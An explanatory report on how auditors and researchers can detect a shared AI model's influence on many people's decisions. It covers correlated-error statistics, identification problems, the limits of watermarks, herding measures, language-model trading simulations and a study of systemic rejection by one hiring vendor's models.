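# Detecting a shared AI model's influence on the decisions of a population

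## What a shared model's footprint is and why it is hard to see

A shared model is a single AI model or scoring system that many people or organisations consult for the same kind of decision. Examples include a chatbot that small investors ask about the same stocks, a program that scores job applicants for hundreds of employers, and one that suggests rents to competing landlords. Scholars use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If the model leans even slightly one way, it can move many decisions in the same direction, which counts as steering whether or not anyone intended it.

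A shared model's footprint is the difference between the decisions a population makes with the model and those it would have made without it. Each decision looks ordinary on its own, such as an investor buying a fund or a manager turning down an applicant. An auditor, a regulator or the model's provider can therefore detect steering only in the overall pattern of decisions, which can also change for many other reasons.

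Using a model, agreeing with it and being influenced by it are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 savers ask a chatbot whether to buy a certain fund, the chatbot recommends it to all of them, and 700 buy. All 1,000 used the model, and 700 agreed with it. If 650 of those buyers would have bought the fund anyway, the model changed the decisions of only 50 people, and its footprint is 50 purchases, or five percentage points. Usage logs contain the 1,000 users, and brokerage records matched to the logs would contain the 700 buyers, but no record identifies the 650 who would have bought anyway. The economist Charles Manski calls such outcomes counterfactual in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), where he explains that a researcher can at most observe what happened to each person under the treatment that person received, not what would have happened under another.

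Because the definition compares whole populations, it includes people who never used the chatbot but followed a friend who had, or who traded at a price that the chatbot's users had moved. The definition also leaves open what "without" the model means. Researchers can use an outage to compare a model with its temporary absence, or an update to compare it with its predecessor, but neither comparison shows how people would decide if chatbots had never existed. A footprint can also be beneficial, such as when a model talks savers out of a fraud.

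### Why small shared errors add up

When people err independently, most of their errors cancel in the average. Shared errors do not cancel. Let σ² be the variance of one person's decision, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's decisions. The variance of the average decision is then

σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

The variance of the sum of n decisions consists of n variance terms of σ² each and n(n−1) covariance terms of ρσ² each, and dividing it by n² gives the formula. The term divided by n shrinks as the crowd grows, but the ρσ² term stays the same. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) derive the same expression for the errors of economic forecasters in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*. They also prove that it holds on average for a group drawn at random from a larger pool, even when some pairs are more alike than others, if ρ is defined as the average covariance divided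 by the average variance.

If 10,000 people decide independently, the standard deviation of their average is σ/100. With a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of their average is (0.000099 + 0.01)σ² = 0.010099σ², so the standard deviation is about σ/10, ten times as large. The 10,000 people then average out their errors no better than 99 independent people would.

Suppose each person either buys or sells, with even odds. If their choices are independent, the share who buy differs from 50% by about half a percentage point on a typical day. With the correlation of 0.01, it differs by about five points. This large effect on the total is hard to see in any one pair of people, who make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. An observer following a single pair would need about 40,000 joint decisions for that gap to reach two standard errors.

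If only one person in ten follows the same model's changing daily advice exactly, and everyone else decides independently, the average correlation across all pairs is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

The formula covers only errors that vary from one day or one question to the next. A model that favours the same fund every day shifts the average but doesn't add to its variance. An observer whose records begin after everyone has adopted such a model would see a steady level of buying, with nothing to compare it to.

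Whether the shared component does damage depends on how good it is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms with independent estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that all used one equally noisy estimate, but a single algorithm that pooled all the independent estimates did best.

### Other reasons why people decide alike

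People made correlated errors long before chatbots existed. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and estimated that errors in forecasts one quarter ahead correlate at about 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. They point to the heavily overlapping information that forecasters use. Such information is a common cause, meaning something other than the model, such as news, that makes people decide alike. A common cause can also be a long-standing bias. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent.

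So zero correlation is seldom a sensible baseline of independence, meaning the agreement to expect if decision-makers did not share a model. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows for agreement among AI models.

Similar decisions among a model's users may have two other explanations. Similar people may choose the same tool, as when cautious investors choose a cautious chatbot but would have traded cautiously without it. Or people may copy one another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both. Shalizi and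 Thomas prove that when the trait behind a friendship is unobserved, nobody can separate its effect from that of imitation using observational data without strong extra assumptions. They note that even a study that matched people on 46 recorded characteristics could not rule out an unrecorded one.

The explanations do differ in what an intervention would change. Restraining Joey keeps Ian on the bridge only if Ian was imitating Joey. Similarly, switching off a chatbot changes its users' trades only if the chatbot was influencing those trades.

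*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) had reached a similar result for groups. A researcher who sees how behaviour is distributed in a population cannot tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members without already knowing who belongs to which group. Even with that knowledge, how much the researcher can infer depends on how the variables that define the groups relate to the variables that affect behaviour directly. Manski named this the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move together. However long they watched, someone who knew no optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or some outside stimulus moves both.

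A reduced form of the linear model in the working-paper version, Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), makes the trouble concrete. Let a trader's buying y depend on the group's average buying ȳ, on news z that reaches the whole group, and on personal quirks u that average to zero:

y = βȳ + γz + u

Here β is the strength of copying and γ is the direct response to news. Averaging over the group gives ȳ = γz/(1−β). Suppose each unit of good news raises the group's buying by two units. The traders could be ignoring one another and responding strongly to news (β = 0, γ = 2), or they could be copying the group and responding half as strongly to news (β = 0.5, γ = 1). In both cases ȳ = 2z exactly, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

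A shared model is another possible explanation that fits the data. If a chatbot reads the same news as traders and recommends buying in proportion to it, the traders may respond only weakly to the news themselves, with the rest of their buying driven by the chatbot's advice. Because that advice follows the news, the two effects look the same in data on the group's behaviour. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026), a restatement of Manski's argument, gives the general remedy as "excluded variation", which is something that changes people's exposure to the suspected influence and affects their behaviour in no other way.

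### Why a watermark does not help

A watermark might seem to avoid these difficulties. It is a hidden statistical mark that a provider puts into a model's output so that a detector can recognise the output later. EU law has required providers to make AI-generated content detectable in this way since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) reports that Anthropic is marking text for users everywhere, and that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the provider section of the same code of practice. Systems already on the EU market had a transition period until 2 December 2026, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

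*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it computes. The watermarking program combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to give every candidate token a set of pseudo-random scores. It then draws candidates using the model's probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament that favors higher scores. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether the text's average is higher than expected by chance. Detection works better on longer texts and when the model had more freedom in choosing words. When the model almost always gives the same answer, the candidates are mostly identical, so the tournament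 can do little to raise the scores.

A watermark needs a long enough text and some freedom in word choice, and a one-word recommendation such as "buy" or "reject" has neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, cites a co-chair of the code's drafting as saying that watermarking affects quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold for such texts is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The deeper obstacle is that the record of a decision may contain no text from the model. A ballot contains a cross, a brokerage order a ticker symbol and a quantity, and a rejection a status in a database, even if the advice behind it ran to several pages and was perfectly watermarked. When people do write something afterwards, they tend to use their own words, and *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing left watermark detection close to random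 guessing.

A mark that survives is evidence of use. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, the mark means only that Claude may have processed the content. It does not show whether the writer would have said the same thing without Claude.

AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, are a partial exception. Text watermarks do not directly apply to their actions either, as *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, but researchers have begun to mark the actions. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) embeds an identifier in an agent's choices of tools and subgoals without changing the overall odds of each choice. Such a mark might help to trace trades that an agent plans and places, but not trades that an investor places through a broker after asking a model for advice.

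### What evidence can stand in for a mark

Investigators are left with four kinds of evidence, which run roughly from the easiest to collect to the hardest to explain away.

Excess agreement means that decisions resemble one another more than they would if they were made independently. In financial markets it usually takes the form of herding, which is trading in the same direction as others more often than independent choice would produce. Measuring excess agreement requires only the decisions themselves, so an outsider can often do it, but the measurement alone can't rule out any explanation other than a shared model.

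A recognisable signature is a quirk of one model that appears in people's decisions, such as a word the model overuses or an odd pattern of prices. Ordinary news would rarely produce the same quirk, so a signature helps identify the source of a shared decision, which agreement alone cannot do. However, people can pick up a quirk from one another, and they may use the model's wording to describe a decision that the model did not change.

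A change in access to a model comes closer to the counterfactual. An outage, a ban or a new version can serve as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes access for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Hedden and Raghavan end their paper by calling for such studies. Other things that happen in the same week can also affect the outcome, so researchers use three standard tools to account for them.

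Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a chatbot fails in one country and daily fund purchases there fall from 100 to 80, while purchases in a neighbouring country that kept access fall from 100 to 95. The estimated effect of losing the chatbot is a drop of 15 purchases a day (20 − 5), assuming purchases would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

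Synthetic control compares the affected series with a weighted mix of unaffected series that matched it before the event, rather than with a single neighbour. If a mix of 60% country A and 40% country B closely tracked the affected country for two years before the failure, and the mix stands at 96 during the failure while the affected country stands at 80, the estimated effect is −16.

A placebo test runs the same analysis where no effect should exist. If the researchers repeat the calculation for 50 ordinary weeks and ten of them produce a gap of 15 or more, then a gap of 15 during the failure is weak evidence of an effect.

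A randomised comparison makes a model's influence much easier to measure. The provider or a researcher randomly chooses who gets the model and keeps the others as a holdout, a group who stay on the old model or go without. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in their tastes and in the news that reaches them. Providers can run such trials on their own users whenever they like, so they can directly measure what some researchers call performative power, the average change in behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. A holdout can still understate a footprint, because its members may copy friends who have the model or trade at prices those friends have moved. The model then affects both groups, and comparing them misses part of its effect.

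None of these methods reveals intent. Under Shalizi and Thomas's definition of identification, if two processes generate the same distribution of observable data, no analysis of that data can tell them apart. A provider might train a chatbot to favour its business partner's fund, or the chatbot might have learned the same preference from an unbalanced set of web pages. If the chatbot gives the same answers in both cases, people make the same purchases, and even a flawless randomised trial would measure the same effect. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as training records, internal messages or the testimony of people who built the model.

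## Herding measures and simulated investors

Trades are among the best-recorded decisions that a shared model can influence, and financial economists were measuring excess agreement in them long before chatbots existed. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced one of the most widely used measures in a 1992 study of American pension funds. For one stock in one period, it is

H = |p − p̄| − E|p − p̄|

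Here p is the share of buyers among the people who traded the stock, and p̄ is the share of buyers across the whole market in the same period. The last term is the average gap that chance would produce if everyone traded independently and bought with probability p̄.

Suppose that in a month when purchases make up half of all trades, 100 people trade a stock and 60 of them buy. The gap between the stock's share of buyers and that half is 0.10. Among 100 independent traders, the number of buyers would differ from an even split by about four on average, a gap of 0.04, so H = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The subtraction matters more when few people trade. Among ten independent traders the average gap is 0.12, so six buyers out of ten give H = −0.02, which is no sign of herding.

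An uneven split between buyers and sellers in one stock is weak evidence of herding, since 100 independent traders would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. Researchers therefore average H over many stocks and periods. Lakonishok and colleagues found an average of 0.027 for the pension funds they studied, a modest amount of herding.

The measure can detect a shared model that gives advice on particular stocks. If one trader in ten follows such a model exactly and the rest choose at random, 55% of traders buy the stocks it recommends and 45% buy the stocks it advises against. With 10,000 traders per stock, chance accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.05 gap between these figures and the 50% average, so H is about 0.046. But H would miss a chatbot that led its users to buy or sell across the whole stock market, because p̄ would move with p and subtracting it would remove the effect.

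A second test needs only prices, which makes it popular where nobody outside the brokerages can see who traded. Eric Chang, Joseph Cheng and Ajay Khorana proposed the usual version in 2000. It starts from the dispersion of returns on day t, meaning the average distance between each stock's return and the market's return R:

D = (1/N) Σ |Rᵢ − R|

The researcher then fits a curve relating dispersion to the size of the market's move:

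D = α + γ₁|R| + γ₂R² + error

In standard pricing theory, stocks differ in their sensitivity to the market. When the market falls by 1%, a sensitive stock might fall by 1.5% and a less sensitive one by 0.5%. When the market falls by 4%, they should fall by 6% and 2%, so the gap between them quadruples. Dispersion should therefore grow in proportion to the size of the move, and γ₂ should be zero. If investors sell all stocks alike in a large fall, returns bunch together and γ₂ is negative.

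For example, if α = 1, γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = −0.03, with returns in per cent, dispersion is 1.48 when the market moves by 2%, rises to 1.75 at 5%, and falls back to 1.48 at 8%. Without the squared term, it would be 3.4 at 8%. The straight line is the baseline for independent decisions, so the test is only as reliable as the pricing theory that predicts that line.

### Copying and reacting to the same signal

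Both measures show that people traded alike, but not why. Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people can end up copying one another in what economists call an information cascade.

Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 100, its price stays at 50, and each trader privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn, see what earlier traders did, and follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two buy, the third infers that both had favourable hints. If the third trader's own hint is unfavourable, it cancels one of these, leaving the equivalent of one favourable hint. The share is then worth 70 on average, which is above its price, so the third trader buys whatever their own hint. The fourth therefore learns nothing from that purchase and faces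 the same choice, as does everyone after. If the share is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two traders both receive favourable hints and everyone buys it.

People can also trade alike without watching one another, because they received the same information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, call this "spurious herding", a term from earlier research. A chatbot's users can easily trade this way, since each asks in private and gets the same answer.

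If 80 of 100 traders split evenly between buying and selling and the other 20 all buy, then 60 people buy and H = 0.06, whether the 20 copied earlier buyers, consulted the same chatbot, or read the same earnings report. The dispersion test doesn't identify the cause either. If many investors sell all their shares in a falling market, returns bunch together and γ₂ turns negative, whether the sellers imitated their neighbours or followed a common adviser.

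AI trading agents can also agree without sharing a model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how agents can come to move together because they interact in the same environment, and argues that using a variety of underlying models would not prevent this.

### Herding as financial firms adopt AI

Researchers can look for AI's contribution by checking whether the dispersion test gives stronger results as AI spreads. Sabkha and Jbir (2025) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, using daily stock returns of major US financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They built an index of each firm's AI adoption from the text of its annual reports. The index covers how intensively a firm uses AI, how its adoption changes over time, and how it compares with its peers.

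Herding grew stronger when markets fell. AI adoption did not raise herding on average, but in falling markets herding was stronger when AI exposure across the whole sector was higher, particularly after 2017. This corresponds to a sharper bend in the curve above. Higher overall adoption was also associated with lower systemic stress in ordinary times. Sabkha and Jbir conclude that AI is a "coordination technology" that makes markets more efficient in calm periods and can amplify collective movements in bad ones.

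That conclusion is stronger than the study's design supports. An annual report may show that a bank talks about AI, but it seldom identifies the model or the decisions the bank uses it for, so two firms with the same score may use different models for different purposes. The returns are also for the firms' own shares, which outside investors trade, rather than for the portfolios the firms manage with AI. Bank shares could therefore fall together even if the investors selling them never consulted a model.

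Other changes over the same period could also explain the link with sector-wide adoption. The whole sector has a single level of adoption at any date, so there is no unaffected group to compare it with. Adoption rose over the same years as index investing, and the period after 2017 includes the pandemic crash of 2020 and the US bank failures of 2023. That period also begins almost five years before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot explain the early part of the pattern. The finding is a reason to look for a shared model's influence specifically during market falls, because an average over all days could hide it.

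### Replacing investors with models

Laboratory experiments can distinguish copying from responses to a common signal because the experimenter decides what each participant knows. Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run on 32 finance professionals in London, with language models in place of the professionals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro and averaged the results. All four models are several generations behind those of late 2026.

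The asset is worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each agent sees past trades and states what it would do after a white signal, which points to 100, and after a blue signal, which points to 0. Both signals are right 70% of the time. An agent that would buy after either signal is ignoring its own information. If most earlier traders also bought, it is copying them. Trading records cannot show this because they contain only the choice made after the signal the agent received.

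In one version, the price fully reflects past trades, so copying them is never profitable. The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of the signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals, and in those cases the models always traded against the crowd. Individual models varied widely, with Llama 3 following its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%.

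In the other version, the price responds too slowly to past trades, so copying them is sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee also ran this version with a prompt that told the models when copying was profitable.

| What the trader would do | Professionals | Language models | Models told when copying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow one signal, sit out on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
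| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

Without that prompt, the models never copied, although copying would have been the profitable choice in 37% of their decisions. In one round, four agents had bought, one had sold and one had sat out, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, and chose to follow whichever signal came. It had left out the earlier trades, which raised those values to 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases.

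How a model's advice affects herding may depend on whether its users have private information. In the experiment, every agent had its own signal. A model that relies on what each user tells it would give different advice to users who know different things, which would dampen cascades. But thousands of savers asking a chatbot about the same company may have no private information, and the chatbot answers them all from the same public news. A model that relies heavily on the information it is given then pushes everyone the same way. Hansen and Lee similarly note that if traders use AI to interpret information, the signals they receive may become more alike.

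The last column of the table adds a second reason for caution. Once the prompt spelled out when copying would pay, models that had never copied made the same trade regardless of the signal in most decisions. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to tune their models for profit in a similar way. They also note that the models needed very detailed guidance, which would be hard to give outside the laboratory because nobody knows in advance which trades are best. (The professionals had received no such guidance, so their figures are not a fair comparison for that column.)

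Small details of presentation had large effects too. The results barely changed when Hansen and Lee replaced white and blue with green for good news and red for bad. When they swapped the two colours, so that red meant good news, the models followed the signal only 51% of the time and traded against it in a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 handled the swap. People who relied on Claude 3.5 in such a situation would all have received the same bad advice, unlike users of Claude 3.7, and an error confined to one model's users would be a recognisable sign of that model's influence.

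*Machine Spirits* (2026) recreates a different laboratory market with six agents over 50 periods. It suggests that the markets in earlier experiments may have been calm because their agents lacked variety, rather than because markets full of AI are generally calm.

Panics depend on what investors expect of one another, which makes them a harder test. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank (ECB), simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could withdraw early. An investor who redeems receives 1. An investor who stays receives

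2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy and W is the number who redeem. The factor 1.25 reflects the losses that the fund takes when it sells assets in a hurry. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 do, and 0.79 if 29 do. So it makes sense to stay if the others stay and to run if they run. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

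The researchers compared language-model investors with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a value for each action and updates it after each payoff. In the simulation, the new value was 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. The programs played 500,000 rounds in each of 25 training runs.

When payoffs were certain, all the Q-learners redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. The researchers then let the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which leaves the average payoff unchanged. The Q-learners now redeemed en masse even in strong conditions, where staying was clearly better. At θ = 0.8, for example, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems, but five defaults in a row cut a learned value of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The Q-learner then redeems,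 and because it experiments less as training goes on, it seldom corrects this mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to the same model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Default risk barely affected them, because they reasoned from average payoffs. In the middle range of θ, some expected the other investors to stay and stayed themselves, while others assumed the worst and redeemed. Tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to change the model's reasoning. Two savers who put the same question to the same chatbot could therefore receive opposite advice, so a model may have influenced its users even when they disagree.

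When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ, they no longer disagreed about strategy. All 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and applied the same rule themselves. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. Against a baseline of 50%, H is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04, so it would show no herding even though one model had made every decision by the same reasoning. The Q-learners' unanimous withdrawals would have put H near its maximum, although no program had copied another or consulted a common adviser.

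Wording also mattered here. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and described an abstract choice between two actions, fewer of the language-model investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language triggers a caution that models learn in training. If so, many worried savers who describe their problem in financial terms could all receive slightly more cautious advice than the payoffs justify, without anyone intending it.

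In all of these simulations, the models place the trades themselves instead of advising a person. A real saver may ignore a recommendation, follow half of it, or ask only after deciding, so a simulation can help predict the advice but not how many people would change their decisions because of it. The people who choose to consult a chatbot may also differ from the London professionals in Hansen and Lee's human benchmark. Evidence about actual investors has to come from changes in their access to a model, such as those caused by ChatGPT outages.

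### What supervisors are building

Financial supervisors worry about shared models partly because they have seen a similar problem without AI. Kerbl (2025), who compares several official assessments of AI in finance, gives the US stock market crash of 1987 as an example. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares as prices fall, and their sales contributed to the largest one-day drop in the market's history.

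In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, an assessment by its scientific advisers. In it, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank the features of AI that could make a crisis worse. They place the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, ahead of the concentration of the industry in a few providers. "Model uniformity" is third, because widespread use of similar models can give firms correlated exposures and amplify market reactions. Their proposals include labels that disclose the use of AI in financial products, stronger circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a sharp fall), and adjusted capital and liquidity requirements.

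So far the warnings concern what could happen. In June 2026 the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden told a conference that AI agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also cites evidence in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but adds that this could change quickly.

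The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, are building an artificial market to study the risk before it appears in market data. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The partners plan to observe how the models interpret information and allocate money, and which conditions strengthen or weaken the correlation between decisions. The BIS's poster for the project also lists tests under stress and trials of possible interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026, and a working prototype and a report were yet to come.

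Operators of an artificial market of this kind can replay the same news with one shared model, with several different models, or with none, and compare the outcomes, which trading records do not allow. They could also check how often H or the dispersion test detects a shared model they know is present. Applying the results to a real market would require knowing which investors use which model, and supervisors do not routinely collect that information. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators extend reporting rules to cover the types of AI that market participants use. For retail investors, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that financial institutions may need to find out whether and how their customers use AI tools.

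## Job applicants screened by one vendor's models

Every score in a screening vendor's records comes from that vendor, and the records follow the same applicant from one employer to the next. Trading records, by contrast, seldom show which investors consulted which model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants by having them play online games. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over the results. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers looked for systemic rejection, where an applicant is turned down everywhere he or she applies.

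### From games to recommendations

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do that job for the client, adds random profiles from its own database, and trains the model to tell the two groups apart. The model then scores each new applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5 and were not recommended.

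Bommasani and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.5 because pymetrics uses it in its own publications and advised them to do the same. Some clients see three colours or five tiers instead of two labels. The researchers count "do not recommend" as a rejection, reasoning that recruiters can't read the 2,404 applications that an average position attracts. This is plausible but uncertain, because they also cite research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking. The data contain only recommendations, and nobody outside the employers knows how many led to interviews or jobs.

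An applicant may take the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics stores the results and reuses them for any application within that period. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. If someone plays badly, every pymetrics client they apply to in that period uses the same poor results, though different clients' models may weigh them differently.

Forty-two models were in use at more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applies to both employers in such a pair gets the same score from each. Very few people in the data did this, so nearly all the agreement in the study comes from separate models scoring the same game results.

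### Testing for independence

The researchers first calculated each position's selection rate s, the share of its applicants that the model recommended. For a person who applied to k positions, the chance of being rejected by all of them, if the decisions were independent, is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants and decide independently, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. This is also the chance that three strangers would all be rejected if each applied to a different one of the positions. The researchers averaged this product over everyone who applied to k positions to get the independence baseline, then compared it with the share of those applicants whom every position rejected. The product is one term of the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes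 in independent trials with different odds.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten. If every position had rejected exactly 41.8% of its applicants, the baseline would have been about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. (The real baseline differs somewhat, because it uses each position's own rate.)

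A chi-squared test, which adds up the gaps between observed and expected counts, gave χ² = 18,481, with p below 0.001. This statistic grows with both the size of the gaps and the number of people, and 534,180 people in the data applied more than once. About 88% of them applied to only two or three positions. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. The outcomes were clearly correlated, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

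To check that the baseline works where no single vendor does the screening, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). In that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a later analysis of the experiment, most vacancies received eight applications, and the outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days. The same résumé generally did not go to several jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one applicant's if they shared a name and the other traits under study, such as age group and club memberships.

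| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Expected to fail everywhere | Failed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Here the observed rates stayed close to the baseline (χ² = 20.05, p = 0.69). Independent decisions would produce gaps at least this large 69% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic assessment, rather than common to screening in general.

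### When applicants differ

The baseline treats applicants to the same positions as interchangeable, which real applicants are not. Suppose that every employer runs its own test and none shares a model or any information with another. Half of the applicants are weak candidates whom each employer rejects 80% of the time, and the other half are strong candidates whom each employer rejects 20% of the time. Every employer then rejects 50% of applicants overall, so the baseline for ten applications is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. The actual rate is

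½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.2¹⁰ = 5.4%

That is more than fifty times the baseline, even though the employers share no model. Within each half of the pool, the employers' decisions are independent. Across the whole pool, the correlation between two employers' decisions about the same person is 0.36, because a rejection by one employer makes it more likely that the person belongs to the weaker half.

A less extreme mixture comes close to the figures in the pymetrics data. Suppose employers decided independently, and each had a 90% chance of rejecting any applicant in one group, made up of 12% of the pool, and a 35% chance of rejecting anyone else. They would reject about 42% of applications overall. About 9% of people who applied to four employers would be rejected by all of them, as would about 4% of those who applied to ten, compared with the observed 10% and 4%. The rates alone therefore cannot rule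 out such a mixture, though they don't show that the pymetrics pool is one, and people who apply to ten jobs probably differ from those who apply to four.

The experiment with fictitious applicants can't rule it out either. Its designers varied traits such as race, gender and age, and chose everything else to make the résumés equally appealing to each employer. This is the right design for measuring discrimination, but it removes the differences that would make some applicants fail everywhere. The remaining differences were small. Kline and colleagues found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. If half the applicants had such names, that gap would raise the expected share failing ten times only from 6.4% to 6.5%, a change too small to detect among 124 applicants.

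The comparison is between real applicants screened by one vendor and nearly identical fictitious applicants who were not. The excess among the real applicants could come from the vendor, the variety among real people, or both. The fictitious applicants also sought entry-level jobs in the United States and heard back about a quarter of the time, while the pymetrics applicants came from many countries, sought jobs up to director level and passed about half the time. Some of the companies in the experiment probably used screening algorithms of their own.

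Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an outside measure of applicants' quality affects their finding on systemic rejection. In *Q&A*, an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Bana told Smith (2026), "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The researchers' summary for the public, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes the tools as shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply, which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

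The 330-day rule might help to separate the explanations. Someone who applies again within 330 days is judged on the same game results, but after that they have to replay the games. Researchers could compare pairs of applications made just under 330 days apart with pairs made just over 330 days apart. If outcomes agreed much more often in the first group, the extra agreement would come from reusing the same session, since lasting differences between people would affect both groups. The comparison would still miss part of the vendor's influence, because if pymetrics' models all penalise caution and other employers' tests do not, a cautious person will fail both before and after the results expire.

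### Rescoring the same people on other models

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so researchers can find out what would have happened if an applicant had applied somewhere else, which they can't do with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models. The results were usable for 939 applicants because the company's systems had changed over the years.

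No applicant was rejected by all 495 models. The least successful was recommended by 52, or about 11%, so systemic rejection in the data depends partly on where people apply. Even so, that applicant would have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models in a random selection of that size.

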